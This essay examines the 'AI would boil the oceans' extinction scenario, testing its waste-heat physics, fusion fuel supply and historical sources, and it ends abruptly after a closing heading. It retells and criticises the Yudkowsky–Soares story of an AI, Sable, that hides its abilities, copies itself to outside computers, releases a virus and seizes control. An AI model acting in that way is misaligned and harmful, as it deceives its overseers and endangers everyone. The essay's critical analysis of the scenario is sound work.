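# Would a misaligned AI boil the oceans? The waste-heat extinction scenario and its critics

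## What does it mean to say that AI would boil the oceans?

"Boiling the oceans" is shorthand, among people who write about AI risk, for a scenario in which advanced AI wipes out humanity by overheating the planet. The scenario begins with a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It is misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those its makers intended, and human survival is not among its aims. Alone or with other such systems, it gains effectively all power over the world, which is known as a takeover. Robots then build factories, power plants and computers on the Earth's surface, and these produce more of the same, much of it running on fusion power. The machinery gives off so much heat that nobody can live on the planet, and everyone dies as a side effect of the construction. In the version by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky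 and Nate Soares, as The Spectator retold it, tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour until the oceans boil.

Nearly all the energy that machines use eventually becomes heat, known as waste heat. A computer turns its electricity into heat almost at once, while a car's motion ends up as heat in the brakes, the tyres and the air. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, therefore treat a civilisation's waste heat as roughly equal to its energy consumption. They quote the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who warned in 1969 that, at the growth rate of his day, human heat would rival the energy coming from the Sun in less than two hundred years. They estimate that a civilisation whose energy use grows by about 1% a year makes its planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years. Clean power would not prevent this warming, because the heat comes from the energy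 use itself rather than from carbon emissions.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who talk of boiling oceans may mean any of three things, and these differ enormously in how much heat they require.

In its mildest sense, the claim refers to lethal warming, which would make the surface unsurvivable for unprotected people at temperatures far below the boiling point of water. Drawing on the biological literature, Balbi and Lingam report that a rapid rise of about 6 kelvin (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius) might be enough to collapse global biodiversity, and that a rise of 10 to 12 kelvin could make large parts of the Earth too hot for humans and other mammals to survive. Other parts would remain survivable, so it must take more warming than that to kill everyone through heat stress alone.

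A stronger claim is that the surface becomes too hot for crops, forests, animals and any other unprotected life. Balbi and Lingam use an average surface temperature of about 330 kelvin (57 °C), some 42 kelvin above today's, as their marker for a general loss of habitability. Around that temperature, many models show a "moist greenhouse", in which water vapour rises high into the atmosphere and the planet begins to lose its water to space.

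Literally boiling the oceans means heating them to their boiling point and turning them to vapour. At today's air pressure, they would have to warm by 85 kelvin from the present average of 15 °C, and evaporating them would then take far more energy than warming them.

Warming could cause extinction without boiling the oceans. Harvests and livestock would fail, and people would die, while the sea was still far below its boiling point. Proving that the oceans could never boil would therefore not rule out extinction from heat. Nor is good evidence that industry could make the Earth unlivable evidence that the oceans would boil.

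### The Earth's heat budget

The Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night and all latitudes. Clouds, ice and other bright surfaces reflect 29% of it, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Earth's Energy Budget*. The planet absorbs the rest, which *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*, also from NASA Earth Observatory, puts at about 240 watts per square metre. The sums below use 235 watts per square metre, which corresponds to a slightly higher reflectivity of 31%. Over the Earth's whole surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that is 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts.

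Humanity produces far less heat than the Earth receives from the Sun. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, 1.7% more than the year before, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of 19 terawatts (19 trillion watts), or about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The Sun supplies some 6,000 times as much. Present-day climate change comes overwhelmingly from greenhouse gases rather than direct heat. Balbi and Lingam put the warming effect of the gases that people have added to the air at 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times the direct heat.

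To keep a steady temperature, the Earth has to send back to space as much energy as it takes in, and it does so as infrared radiation. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Turned round, this gives the temperature at which a planet settles:

T = (j/σ)^(1/4)

Here j is the heat that each square metre must shed, in watts, T is the temperature in kelvin, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. With sunlight alone, j is 235 and T is 254 kelvin, or −19 °C. The heat from human energy use today raises T by about a hundredth of a degree.

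If energy use grew a thousandfold, waste heat would rise from 0.037 to 37 watts per square metre, j would become 272, and T would become 263 kelvin, a warming of between 9 and 10 kelvin. (Starting from the rounded figure of 0.04 gives just over 10.) Most casual statements that a thousandfold increase would wreck the biosphere rest on this calculation, which is sound as a first estimate.

### What the formula leaves out

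The formula gives an average surface temperature of 254 kelvin for the Earth, but the actual figure is 288. The difference is the natural greenhouse effect: the atmosphere absorbs infrared from the ground and sends part of it back down. Balbi and Lingam account for this with a fixed factor that raises every temperature in proportion, and the thousandfold example then gives nearly 11 kelvin of warming. Using 235 watts per square meter for absorbed sunlight, we can solve the same equation for the power needed to cause each level of damage.

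| Condition | Average warming | Extra heat (W/m²) | Multiple of 2025 energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible collapse of biodiversity | 6 K | 20 | 540 |
| Large regions too hot for mammals | 12 K | 42 | 1,100 |
| Moist greenhouse | 42 K | 170 | 4,600 |
| Average surface at 100 °C | 85 K | 426 | 11,000 |

By these numbers, boiling the sea would take about ten times the power that would make large regions too hot for mammals. But the lower rows are misleading because the equation holds the atmosphere fixed, and a real atmosphere would change as it warmed. Balbi and Lingam regard the equation's results as underestimates for that reason.

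The most important change is the increase in water vapour. Warmer seas evaporate more, and because vapour is a greenhouse gas, the surface warms further. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013) explain in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* that once there is enough vapour, the air becomes opaque to infrared at every wavelength, and only its upper layers can radiate to space. The outgoing radiation then cannot rise above about 282 watts per square metre, however hot the ground gets. A planet that absorbs more than this cannot reach a new balance until all its water has evaporated, a process climate scientists call the runaway greenhouse.

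The thousandfold example comes close to that ceiling, since 235 or 240 watts of sunlight plus 37 of waste heat make 272 to 277. Heat from machines would add to the danger just as extra sunlight would. Kane and Miles (2026), in *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon*, study planets around other stars where this may happen naturally. Gravity flexes the rock and heats the interior, and that heat, added to starlight the planet could otherwise tolerate, can tip it into a runaway. They set the threshold at 295 watts. Using the two ceilings, simple theory puts the danger point for the Earth at roughly 1,100 to 1,600 times present energy use.

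Melting ice also adds to the warming, because it uncovers darker land and water, which absorb more sunlight. The effect of clouds is harder to predict. In three-dimensional simulations by Leconte and colleagues, clouds formed higher up, where they trapped more heat than they kept out, although researchers had long expected thicker clouds to steady the climate by reflecting more sunlight.

The account above omits the dry air of the subtropics, which works in our favour because it lets out more infrared than a saturated atmosphere could. For this reason, Leconte and colleagues found a later onset of the runaway than one-dimensional models had given, at 375 watts of sunlight per square metre. That figure counts incoming light before reflection, so it should be compared with today's 341, not the 282 above, and it amounts to a Sun 10% brighter. Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023), in *First exploration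 of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, got the same threshold for an Earth with continents and roughly modern carbon dioxide, but they used a later version of Leconte's model, so this is not independent confirmation.

A thousandfold increase in energy use would release 37 watts of waste heat per square metre, which at the Earth's present reflectivity equals the extra warmth from a Sun about 16% brighter. If the Leconte model is right, sustaining that increase for long enough would take the Earth past the point of no return. Other models predict less warming. *Detectability of biosignatures in warm, water-rich atmospheres* (2024) reports average temperatures of 308 and 319 kelvin (35 and 46 °C) in two scenarios with a Sun 20% brighter, against about 360 kelvin in an earlier three-dimensional study with a Sun 21% brighter. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) also warn in *Maximum Lifetime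 of the Vegetative Biosphere* that the simpler climate models in use since the 1990s may have overestimated the warming from a brightening Sun. These results differ widely, but the bare equation gives only about 302 kelvin for a Sun 20% brighter, less than any of these simulations, so the figure of ten degrees for a thousandfold increase is more likely too low than too high.

These results also mean that the power that would eventually empty the seas may not be much greater than the power that would kill people, although people would die long before the seas were gone. In the simulations of Chaverot and colleagues, the runaway takes hold at a surface temperature of about 340 kelvin, or 67 °C. The sea then evaporates without any further increase in heating, and the surface ends up hundreds of degrees hotter. Evaporating all the Earth's water would take so long that the team could not simulate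 it, and they stopped after the equivalent of 10 to 15 metres of ocean had evaporated.

How long the heating lasts also matters for the milder outcome. The formula gives the temperature at which the planet finally settles, but not how long that takes. Oceans absorb a great deal of heat before they warm much, so a short burst of industry would do less harm than one would expect from the formula.

The scenario usually involves fusion because the source of the energy affects how much heat it adds. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels release heat that would otherwise have stayed stored in the fuel. A solar panel on the ground mostly intercepts light that would have warmed the Earth anyway, so it adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than what it covers. Balbi and Lingam estimate that even perfectly black panels cause only about 30% of the heating that the same amount of nuclear power would.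 Covering the entire Earth with panels would add at most about 100 watts per square metre, whereas fusion plants could keep adding heat until their fuel ran out. The panels could still be enough to boil the oceans, since Kane and Miles note that an Earth which reflected nothing would already exceed their runaway threshold.

### What else has to be true

This arithmetic does not depend on AI. The heat would cause human extinction only if five further conditions all hold, though something else might kill everyone even if one of them fails.

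1. The AI is indifferent to human survival. Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, limits his argument to an AI "truly indifferent to humanity", and he told commenters that he was not defending the indifference itself there. An AI that cared even slightly might put up sunshades, or build somewhere else.

2. Industry grows very fast. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings. At last year's growth rate of 1.7% it would take about 410 years, which would leave people plenty of time to respond; with a doubling time of one year it would take ten. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, thought that development at top speed would wreck the human habitat and kill many people incidentally. He had the by-products of industry in general in mind, of which waste heat is one.

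3. The growth takes place on Earth. Factories in orbit or on asteroids can shed their heat into space, and a Dyson swarm, a vast set of collectors around the Sun, would offer far more energy than any terrestrial industry. Balbi and Lingam list a move into space among the ways in which a civilisation could escape the limit on its home planet.

4. The heating lasts long enough. Call the period in which industry on Earth releases enough heat to cause lethal warming the heating window. If the AI passes through it quickly, because it leaves for space or finishes what it was building, the oceans may soak up much of the heat before the surface becomes deadly.

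5. People are still alive when the heat comes. Soares gives another reason why an indifferent AI might kill us, namely that a humanity which has built one superintelligence could build a rival to it. An AI that acted on that reasoning would have every incentive to do so early, and the waste heat would then warm a planet with nobody left on it.

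## Who has made the claim, and what exactly did they say?

The physics behind the phrase is older than the worry about AI. Balbi and Lingam record that Mikhail Budyko based his 1969 warning on a calculation he had made in 1961. The result depends heavily on how fast energy use grows. To match the energy Earth gets from sunlight within two hundred years, energy use would have to grow from today's level by roughly 4.5% a year, doubling about every 16 years. Budyko started from the lower consumption of the 1960s, so he presumably assumed faster growth. At the 2025 growth rate of 1.7%, matching sunlight would take about 500 years.

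In 1972 Budyko added that the warming is roughly proportional to the heat released, as long as that heat is small compared with sunlight. Balbi and Lingam derive the same rule, which with present-day values gives about 0.3 degrees of warming for each extra watt per square metre. They also list others who took up the idea, including Larry Niven, who used waste heat in his science fiction novel *Ringworld* (1970); von Hoerner, who wrote in 1975 about the limit it sets on growth; and Chaisson, who estimated in 2008 that present trends would cause about 10 kelvin of warming in 350 years. In the scientific work they list, the heat comes from a civilisation's own growth over centuries.

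### Freitas's limit of 10¹⁵ watts

Work on nanotechnology, the proposed engineering of devices atom by atom, extended the argument from growing economies to self-copying machines. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Robert Freitas (1999) asked how many medical nanorobots, each about a thousandth of a millimetre across, the world could run at once without upsetting its climate. He put the ceiling for the whole Earth at about 10¹⁵ watts and called it the "hypsithermal limit", a term he credited to climatologists.

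Freitas based that number on comparisons with other energy flows, not on a climate model. Human technology released about 1.2 × 10¹³ watts in 1998, and the Earth's vegetation uses about 10¹⁴. Climatologists had speculated that 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, around 1% of the sunlight reaching the planet, might melt the polar ice caps. Freitas chose half of that and called it a fairly liberal estimate.

Spread over the Earth's surface, 10¹⁵ watts is 2 watts per square metre, about fifty times the heat from present energy use. By Budyko's rule, that would warm the Earth by about 0.6 of a degree. The greenhouse gases that people have already added have a larger effect. Freitas meant his limit as a cap for people who want to keep the climate they have, so anyone who cites it as the point at which people die is misreading it.

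Freitas assumed that working nanorobots give off about 10 kilowatts per kilogram, so the cap allows 10¹¹ kilograms of them worldwide, or 10 kilograms and 100 kilowatts for each of ten billion people. He doubted that engineering could raise the cap very far. He thought giant sunshades and planetary heat pumps would ruin photosynthesis or the climate, and that even removing the greenhouse gases would raise the cap by a factor of 10 to 20 at most. He saw moving into space as the only lasting solution.

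Readers of the Extropians mailing list, an early online forum for people interested in radical future technology, began discussing the number at once. *Re: Understanding nanotech* (1999), a message on the list, quotes Robert Bradbury reporting a reply from Freitas, who now gave a range of 100 to 1,000 kilowatts per person. Bradbury added that anyone who wanted more would have to buy it from someone else, "if you are going to be ethical at any rate". The list member who answered him hoped for two to ten times the upper figure. He worried less about upsetting the heat balance because he expected all the energy to come from sunlight that the Earth was already receiving. At ten times Freitas's upper figure, ten billion people would use 10¹⁷ watts, nearly as much as all the sunlight the planet absorbs.

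Bradbury's aside about ethics matters for what came later, because a limit like this restrains only those who care about the consequences of exceeding it.

### Gray goo, slowed down by its own heat

A year later, Freitas moved on from robots that serve people to robots that could consume the biosphere. Eric Drexler, who did most to popularise nanotechnology, had warned in his book *Engines of Creation* that self-copying machines might reduce the biosphere to dust in days, a danger widely known as "gray goo". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) tried to calculate how fast that could happen. "Ecophagy" is his word for devouring an ecosystem. If copying speed were the only limit, a robot that built a copy of itself every 100 seconds could have enough descendants to use up the biosphere in about two hours.

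Heat gets in the way. Freitas considered the last doubling of the robot population, when it consumes what remains of the biosphere, and asked how long that must take if the Earth is to stay below a given temperature:

t = E / (P_out − P_sun)

Here E is the heat the last doubling releases, P_out is the power the Earth radiates at the chosen temperature, and P_sun is the power of incoming sunlight. The formula is the previous section's heat budget, solved for time. With current designs in mind, he assumed that building each kilogram of robot would release 100 megajoules, and he took the world's biomass as 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. That makes E about 5 × 10²³ joules. He left out the greenhouse effect, so his Earth starts at 281 kelvin (8 °C) rather than the real 288.

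| Average temperature allowed | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 285 K (12 °C) | about 19 months |
| 300 K (27 °C) | about 4 months |
| 320 K (47 °C) | about 6 weeks |
| 373 K (100 °C) | about 12 days |

The first row is the source of Freitas's best-known result, that gray goo would need about 20 months to finish if it warmed the planet by only 4 °C. He found this hopeful, because slow robots would leave time to act and fast ones would run so hot that the authorities would notice them sooner. The result depends on the 100-megajoule figure, though. If robots could be built with a thousandth of that energy, every time in the table would fall by a factor of 1,000, and the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling any water. Freitas knew of no design that could be built with so little energy.

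In this paper, boiling is a limit on the robots. Freitas reasoned that above 373 kelvin living things would boil, and robots that depend on chemistry in water could no longer digest them. He also dismissed the idea of robots eating rock, because ordinary rock contains so little usable energy. Neither limit would apply to the machines in the later AI scenario. They run on fusion and don't need living matter, so they can keep working on a planet too hot for anything else.

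Freitas also considered whether the sea might absorb the heat. Burning the entire biosphere at once would release about 10²³ joules, which would warm the oceans and the land by only a hundredth of a degree if the heat spread evenly. He did not think it would, because the robots would be sitting on leaves and wood under a layer of still air.

Other members of the same circle read the paper closely. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Hal Finney (2000) raised several concerns but thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often dealt in generalities. Peter McCluskey objected that the robots didn't need to digest everything quickly. They could cut most living things into pieces small enough to kill them, leave the energy-intensive work for later, and so destroy the biosphere before releasing much of the heat. I think this is a serious objection to relying on heat as an early warning,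 and it applies equally to the claim that heat would be the cause of death.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then in his early twenties, also posted on the list. *Re: Homework* (2001), a reply to him dated 11 January, quotes him on a war between attacking and defending nanorobots. He argued that waste heat is perhaps the greatest constraint on any machine that works inside a living environment, but that attackers have "no moral problem with dumping kilowatts of waste heat into the environment". Defenders do, he argued, because there is little point in protecting a leaf with a method that sets it on fire.

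He was writing about leaves, not fusion or the oceans, but he had already made the point on which the AI scenario later relies, that heat restrains only those who care about what it destroys. The list member who replied to him disputed the numbers instead, calling most calculations of this kind "largely bogus". He noted that a human brain runs on 15 to 20 watts and a bee's on about a microwatt, and saw no reason why engineers could not match biology. This is a fair criticism of any fixed figure for heat per kilogram, but it doesn't address how many machines there would be.

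### What Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025

The claim reached a general audience with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, and Soares is its president. *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (Tom Johnson, 2026) quotes the book's own words for the scenario, in which a superintelligence runs its fusion plants and factories so hot that the Earth heats "enough to boil the oceans".

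Johnson also summarises the story in which this heating occurs. An AI called Sable hides its abilities, copies itself to outside computers and releases a virus that causes widespread cancer. People come to depend on treatments that AI designs for them, which gives Sable time to secure its position. Later it develops tiny molecular machines and fusion reactors. The fusion plants multiply until the Earth is too hot for people, though not for factories, and the oceans boil off as coolant. Finally, the machines turn all the Earth's matter into factories, solar panels and computers. Johnson is a technical writer who discloses that some of his content is AI-assisted, so his summary deserves a little less trust than the phrase he quotes.

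Two different things happen to the planet in that summary. Lethal warming comes first. Then the sea boils away, when people are already dead, and here the water has a job, since it carries heat off the machinery. (Using the sea as a coolant would not rid the planet of the heat, which must still escape to space.)

Yudkowsky and Soares forecast extinction, but not the particular route to it. They write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and add that they are not exaggerating. Johnson reports their comparison with an ice cube in hot water, where nobody can predict the path of each molecule but anybody can predict that the ice will melt. In The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls the part of the book with the virus a "sci-fi parable" and notes that Yudkowsky and Soares take care to say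 they do not expect this scenario in particular. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, a review from the month the book was published, also describes chapters seven to nine as fiction.

Heat also plays a small part in the non-fiction argument. The Argument's reviewer, summarising the case that an AI would kill people as a side effect of other work, gives three examples: using up the oxygen in the air, running operations that produce a lot of waste heat, and making sure that nobody builds a rival AI. The general point does not depend on the waste-heat example, because an AI might still use up the oxygen without warming the planet.

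Collier says that Yudkowsky and Soares devote chapter five to arguing that an AI with alien values will kill everyone, because keeping people alive and flourishing is not the most efficient way to serve those values. They answer five hopes: that people might be useful to the AI, trade with it, be replaced by some other version of humanity that it finds useful, make good pets, or not be worth the trouble of killing. In *Its Favorite Things*, their online supplement to the chapter, they name two central themes of their further answers: that humans are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly.

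If those claims about what an AI would want are right, they explain why it would not stop for our sake. They do not show that it would build enough on Earth, for long enough, to heat the planet, or that it would choose Earth over the rest of the solar system. Showing that requires growth rates and quantities of power, which the story of Sable assumes rather than derives.

### What the retellings kept and dropped

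Reviewers shortened the passage in different ways. The Spectator's version keeps the hourly copying and the most dramatic outcome, boiling oceans. A reader who saw only that sentence would take it as the authors' prediction and assume that people survive until the water boils. The Argument's reviewer kept the waste heat but left out the oceans, which makes the claim much easier to defend.

They also disagreed about how much the book had proved. The Argument's reviewer found much of it exasperating and complained of having to reconstruct half the argument, but was convinced by the narrower point that most things a superintelligence might do would kill people as a side effect. Collier was more critical. She called the diamond-strong molecular machines in the Sable story a "Yudkowsky classic" and objected that the book barely explains why AI would leap so suddenly beyond human ability. Her objection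 also matters for the waste-heat scenario, because people would have far less time to interfere with a fusion industry built almost overnight than with one that took decades.

Johnson enjoyed the "cataclysmic imagination" but felt that the book had by then become science fiction. He compared the boiling seas with the mushroom cloud, which frightens people because they have seen what it stands for, and said the seas did not affect him that way. He also quoted the philosopher William MacAskill, who called the book's fiction, parables and analogies "a poor substitute for arguments". MacAskill was speaking of the whole book, but his complaint fits the ocean passage well, because a story can show that a sequence of events is coherent without showing that it is likely.

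### Asking for the model behind the phrase

Both halves of the idea have appeared on LessWrong, the forum where much of the AI-risk debate takes place. *Could waste heat become an environment problem in the future (centuries)?* raised the question without involving AI. It assumed that fusion becomes cheap, human energy use grows a hundredfold and half of the energy escapes as heat. The heat would then equal about 1% of incoming sunlight, the level at which Freitas's climatologists had feared for the ice caps. The post suggested geoengineering, limits on energy use or settling other planets, but found fault with each, and it received no replies.

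A question about AI drew more interest. A user had noticed people talking about advanced AIs "boiling the oceans", suspected that the phrase came from a specific model of energy and heat, and asked what the model was and whether anyone had published it. One reply gave the thousandfold calculation set out in the previous section. It used energy consumption for 2023, so the exchange dates from 2023 or later.

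Another participant knew of no citation but said that, as he understood the reasoning, fusing the Earth's hydrogen could release enough energy to boil the oceans, or at least to make the planet uninhabitable for people living as they do now. He did not expect this to happen, partly because he thought it would save an AI very little time.

A third reply was based on nanotechnology. It estimated that, at 10 kilowatts per kilogram, 16 kilograms of active machinery for each of ten billion people would be enough to melt the polar ice caps, and that boiling the oceans should take only a couple more orders of magnitude. The machinery for melting the ice would run at a total of 1.6 × 10¹⁵ watts. Freitas had used very nearly the same power per kilogram and threshold for the ice in 1999. The estimate for the oceans also agrees with the simple equation, which gives an average surface temperature of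 100 °C at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, some 130 times the power needed to melt the ice. The person who replied also doubted that AIs would want to boil the oceans.

The heat calculation therefore had a published basis that was about 25 years old. Freitas had written it for people deciding how many robots they could safely own, and he assumed they would stop at the limit. People answering on the forum covered the energy and the arithmetic for an AI that did not stop, but said much less about why it would build on Earth. Two of those who explained how the oceans could boil thought this probably would not happen.

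## Could fusion-powered industry release that much heat?

The forum participant who thought that fusing the Earth's hydrogen could boil the oceans gave no figures. The Earth does have far more than enough hydrogen to do it. Fusing it fast enough is much harder, and nobody has yet built the machines needed.

### Why fusion rather than sunlight

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a thought experiment by the physicist Freeman Dyson in which a solar-powered, rock-eating machine copies itself across the desert until its descendants supply a hundred times the power output of the United States. In this account, the machine "generates no waste heat at all" because it only uses energy that would have heated the desert air anyway. That holds only if the machines are no darker than the sand they cover.

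Balbi and Lingam give a formula for how much darker surfaces matter. If the ground reflects a fraction A of the sunlight and the panels reflect a smaller fraction Aₛ, then

extra heat / power collected = (A − Aₛ) / (1 − Aₛ)

Their figure of 30% for perfectly black panels comes from this formula, which counts all the light a panel absorbs as usable power, but real panels waste most of it. Suppose 100 watts of sunlight fall on ground that reflects 30 of them. A panel that reflects only 10 adds 20 watts of heat. If it turns a fifth of the 90 watts it absorbs into electricity, it supplies 18 watts. An ordinary panel could therefore add slightly more heat than it supplies in electricity.

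A fusion plant would release more than twice as much heat as the electricity it supplies. ITER, the international project building an experimental reactor in southern France, says that a fusion plant with the output of a 1,000-megawatt coal plant would need 250 kilograms of fuel a year. Fusing that much fuel over a year would release energy at an average rate of about 2,700 megawatts. About 1,700 megawatts would escape as heat at the plant, and the other 1,000 would become heat after customers used the electricity.

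The more important difference is that fusion, unlike solar power, is not limited by the amount of sunlight reaching Earth. Perfect panels over every square metre of land and sea would collect about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly 9,000 times today's energy use. Balbi and Lingam note that to exceed this, a civilisation would have to bring in extra sunlight with mirrors or panels in space, which would heat the planet just as a new power source on the ground would.

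### The fuel in the sea

Ordinary hydrogen fuses too slowly to be useful as reactor fuel. Even the Sun takes billions of years to burn its supply. Power plants would use deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, says that one hydrogen atom in 6,420 is deuterium and that a cubic metre of seawater contains 33 grams of it. The US Department of Energy gives a similar figure of about one atom in 6,500.

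College Physics Answers, a website of worked textbook problems, uses an energy yield of 3.37 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram of deuterium, an ocean volume of 1.338 billion cubic kilometres and a density of 1,029 kilograms per cubic metre. The yield assumes that the products of the first reactions also fuse. The sums below use standard values for heating and vaporising water, and start from 4 °C because the deep sea is much colder than the surface.

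| Quantity | Per cubic metre of sea | Whole ocean |
|---|---|---|
| Deuterium | 33 g | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ kg |
| Energy if all of it fuses | 1.1 × 10¹³ J | 1.5 × 10³¹ J |
| Heat to reach 100 °C | 3.9 × 10⁸ J | 5 × 10²⁶ J |
| Further heat to vaporise it | 2.3 × 10⁹ J | 3 × 10²⁷ J |

A cubic metre of seawater thus holds enough deuterium to boil away about 4,000 cubic metres. The size of the ocean cancels out of this ratio, so an error in its volume would make no difference. (Steam from a boiling ocean would press down on the water below and raise its boiling point. That changes how the total divides between heating and vaporising, but hardly changes its scale.)

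Planet Forward's *Is There a Practical Form of Nuclear Fusion?*, which promotes a scheme for generating power from nuclear explosions, gives a similar total of 4.6 × 10¹⁶ kilograms of deuterium. It estimates that this would release about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, although its own inputs give only 1.2 × 10³¹. Either figure is thousands of times the energy needed to boil the oceans. An industry using a thousand times today's energy would burn about 1.8 million tonnes of deuterium a year, so the supply would last about 25 million years.

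But deuterium is difficult to fuse on its own, so engineers plan to fuse it with tritium, a heavier and radioactive form of hydrogen, which works at a lower temperature. Tritium is very rare in nature. According to *What is fusion fuel?*, a page from Britain's fusion agency, UKAEA, power plants would make it by surrounding the reactor with a blanket of lithium, which neutrons from the reaction convert into tritium.

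Seawater contains far less lithium than deuterium, only about 0.2 grams per cubic metre. If a plant could convert every atom of that lithium, it would release enough heat to boil the oceans roughly 15 times over. Lithium-6, the form that yields tritium most easily, makes up only about one in thirteen lithium atoms and would provide just over enough heat to boil them once. Rocks contain more lithium, so there would probably still be enough fuel, but only an industry that could fuse pure deuterium would have several thousand times what it needed.

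### Could ordinary nuclear power do it?

In the same forum exchange, someone suggested that enough present-day nuclear plants could boil the oceans. Another participant replied that fissile material is limited and, recalling from memory, said it held about ten times as much energy as fossil fuel reserves. If those reserves could supply today's energy use for a century, ten times as much energy would be 6 × 10²³ joules, about a thousandth of the heat needed to bring the oceans to 100 °C.

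That estimate leaves out the uranium dissolved in seawater, the subject of the World Economic Forum's *'Uranium from seawater' is sufficient to generate 13,000 years' worth of energy* (2016). If the 13,000 years refers to world energy use at its 2025 level, the uranium would supply 8 × 10²⁴ joules. That much heat, spread evenly through the oceans, would warm them by less than 1.5 degrees.

Most of today's reactors split less than 1% of the uranium mined for them, while breeder reactors could in principle split nearly all of it. Seawater contains about 3 milligrams of uranium per cubic metre, and splitting all of it would release roughly two thirds of the heat needed to bring the oceans to 100 °C, before vaporising any water. To boil the oceans by fission, an AI would have to mine ordinary rock, which contains a few grams of uranium per tonne. Using uranium alone, it would need to process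 roughly the top 40 metres of all the land on Earth.

The reply was right about boiling the oceans with current technology, but that doesn't settle whether fission could kill people. According to the simple heat equation, large regions become too hot for mammals when energy use reaches 1,100 times today's rate. Energy that would last 13,000 years at today's rate would last about 12 years at that level. An AI that never mastered fusion might therefore still have enough fuel for a lethal industry, if it could extract uranium from seawater quickly enough.

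### How much power boiling would take

With fuel so plentiful, the limit is how fast industry can release the energy. The next table shows how long it would take to boil the oceans at different levels of extra power, on the generous assumption that no heat escapes to space.

| Extra power, compared with absorbed sunlight | Multiple of 2025 energy use | Years to reach 100 °C | Further years to vaporise |
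|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 1,000 | 880 | 5,200 |
| Equal | 6,300 | 140 | 820 |
| 10 times | 63,000 | 14 | 82 |
| 100 times | 630,000 | 1.4 | 8 |

Some heat escapes to space, which matters most in the upper rows of the table. At a thousand times today's energy use, the Earth would be radiating heat away as fast as the machines added it long before the oceans reached boiling point, unless water vapour set off a runaway greenhouse effect.

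In the second row, sunlight and machines together supply 470 watts per square metre. A steam-filled atmosphere can release only about 282 of those, leaving 188 to heat the sea. Boiling it dry therefore takes about 1,200 years instead of 960. In the bottom row, the losses are too small to matter.

Boiling the oceans dry within ten years therefore takes around 600 times as much power as making large regions too hot for mammals. The gap is smaller if the AI is willing to wait many centuries. But in the popular version, the seas boil while the machines are still multiplying, which requires the power level at the bottom of the table. An industry growing towards that level would pass the level lethal to mammals long before.

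Heat would also become a problem for the machines. An industry at the level of the bottom row releases over 23,000 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Boiling water can absorb most of that heat until the water runs out. The planet then has to radiate the heat away, which it can do only at about 800 kelvin (530 °C) or more. In calculating when a ball of nanorobots would burst into flame, Freitas assumes that diamond burns in air at 1,070 kelvin, but he warns that nanomachinery may fail well below that temperature. Today's computer chips would fail at far lower temperatures.

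An AI that wanted working factories would thus have a selfish reason to stop short of the bottom row, or to move elsewhere. That reason would not lead it to stop at 50 or 60 °C, which is too hot for people but not for machinery.

### Fusion power in 2026

None of these plants exists yet. In 2022, a fusion reaction at the US National Ignition Facility released more energy than it had taken to start, according to POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy*. That comparison counts the laser energy delivered to the target but not the much larger amount of electricity that ran the lasers. Nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026), a reposted press feature, reports that no fusion experiment has produced more electricity than its own facility consumes. Even so, investors put a record $3.8 billion into fusion start-ups in the first eight months of 2026,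 against $3.3 billion in the whole of 2025.

The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a demonstration machine called SPARC in Massachusetts. It was 75% complete in April, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company expects the first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2027. The company plans to follow it with a 400-megawatt power plant called ARC in Virginia in the early 2030s.

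The company has published papers that it says "confirm" that ARC will produce more electricity than it consumes. In *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026), other researchers say that only results from a working reactor could validate those predictions. Helion Energy plans to deliver power sooner, supplying Microsoft with electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026).

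Materials may be a harder problem than the plasma. In *After 70 years of false starts, fusion energy is finally gaining momentum*, Jacobs calls them the most intractable obstacle, because the structure around the plasma must survive intense heat and constant neutron bombardment.

These difficulties are a good reason to distrust the companies' dates. They are a weaker objection to the AI scenario, which assumes that the AI is a far better engineer than any human, and hydrogen bombs have already shown that people can release large amounts of fusion energy on Earth. The number of plants needed is a stronger objection. Nuclear News' *From SPARC to ARC* (2026) says that Commonwealth Fusion Systems wants to deploy "thousands" of plants. If they were as efficient as ITER's example, ten thousand plants the size of ARC would release about 11 terawatts of heat, a little over half of today's energy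 use. Reaching a thousand times today's use would take about 18 million such plants.

The tiny generators in the Yudkowsky and Soares story are even further from anything engineers have built. ITER's reactor will weigh 23,000 tons, and fusion machines of its kind are large partly because a small plasma loses heat too quickly. Nobody has shown that a fusion plant could be tiny, let alone build a copy of itself.

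### Ten kilowatts per kilogram

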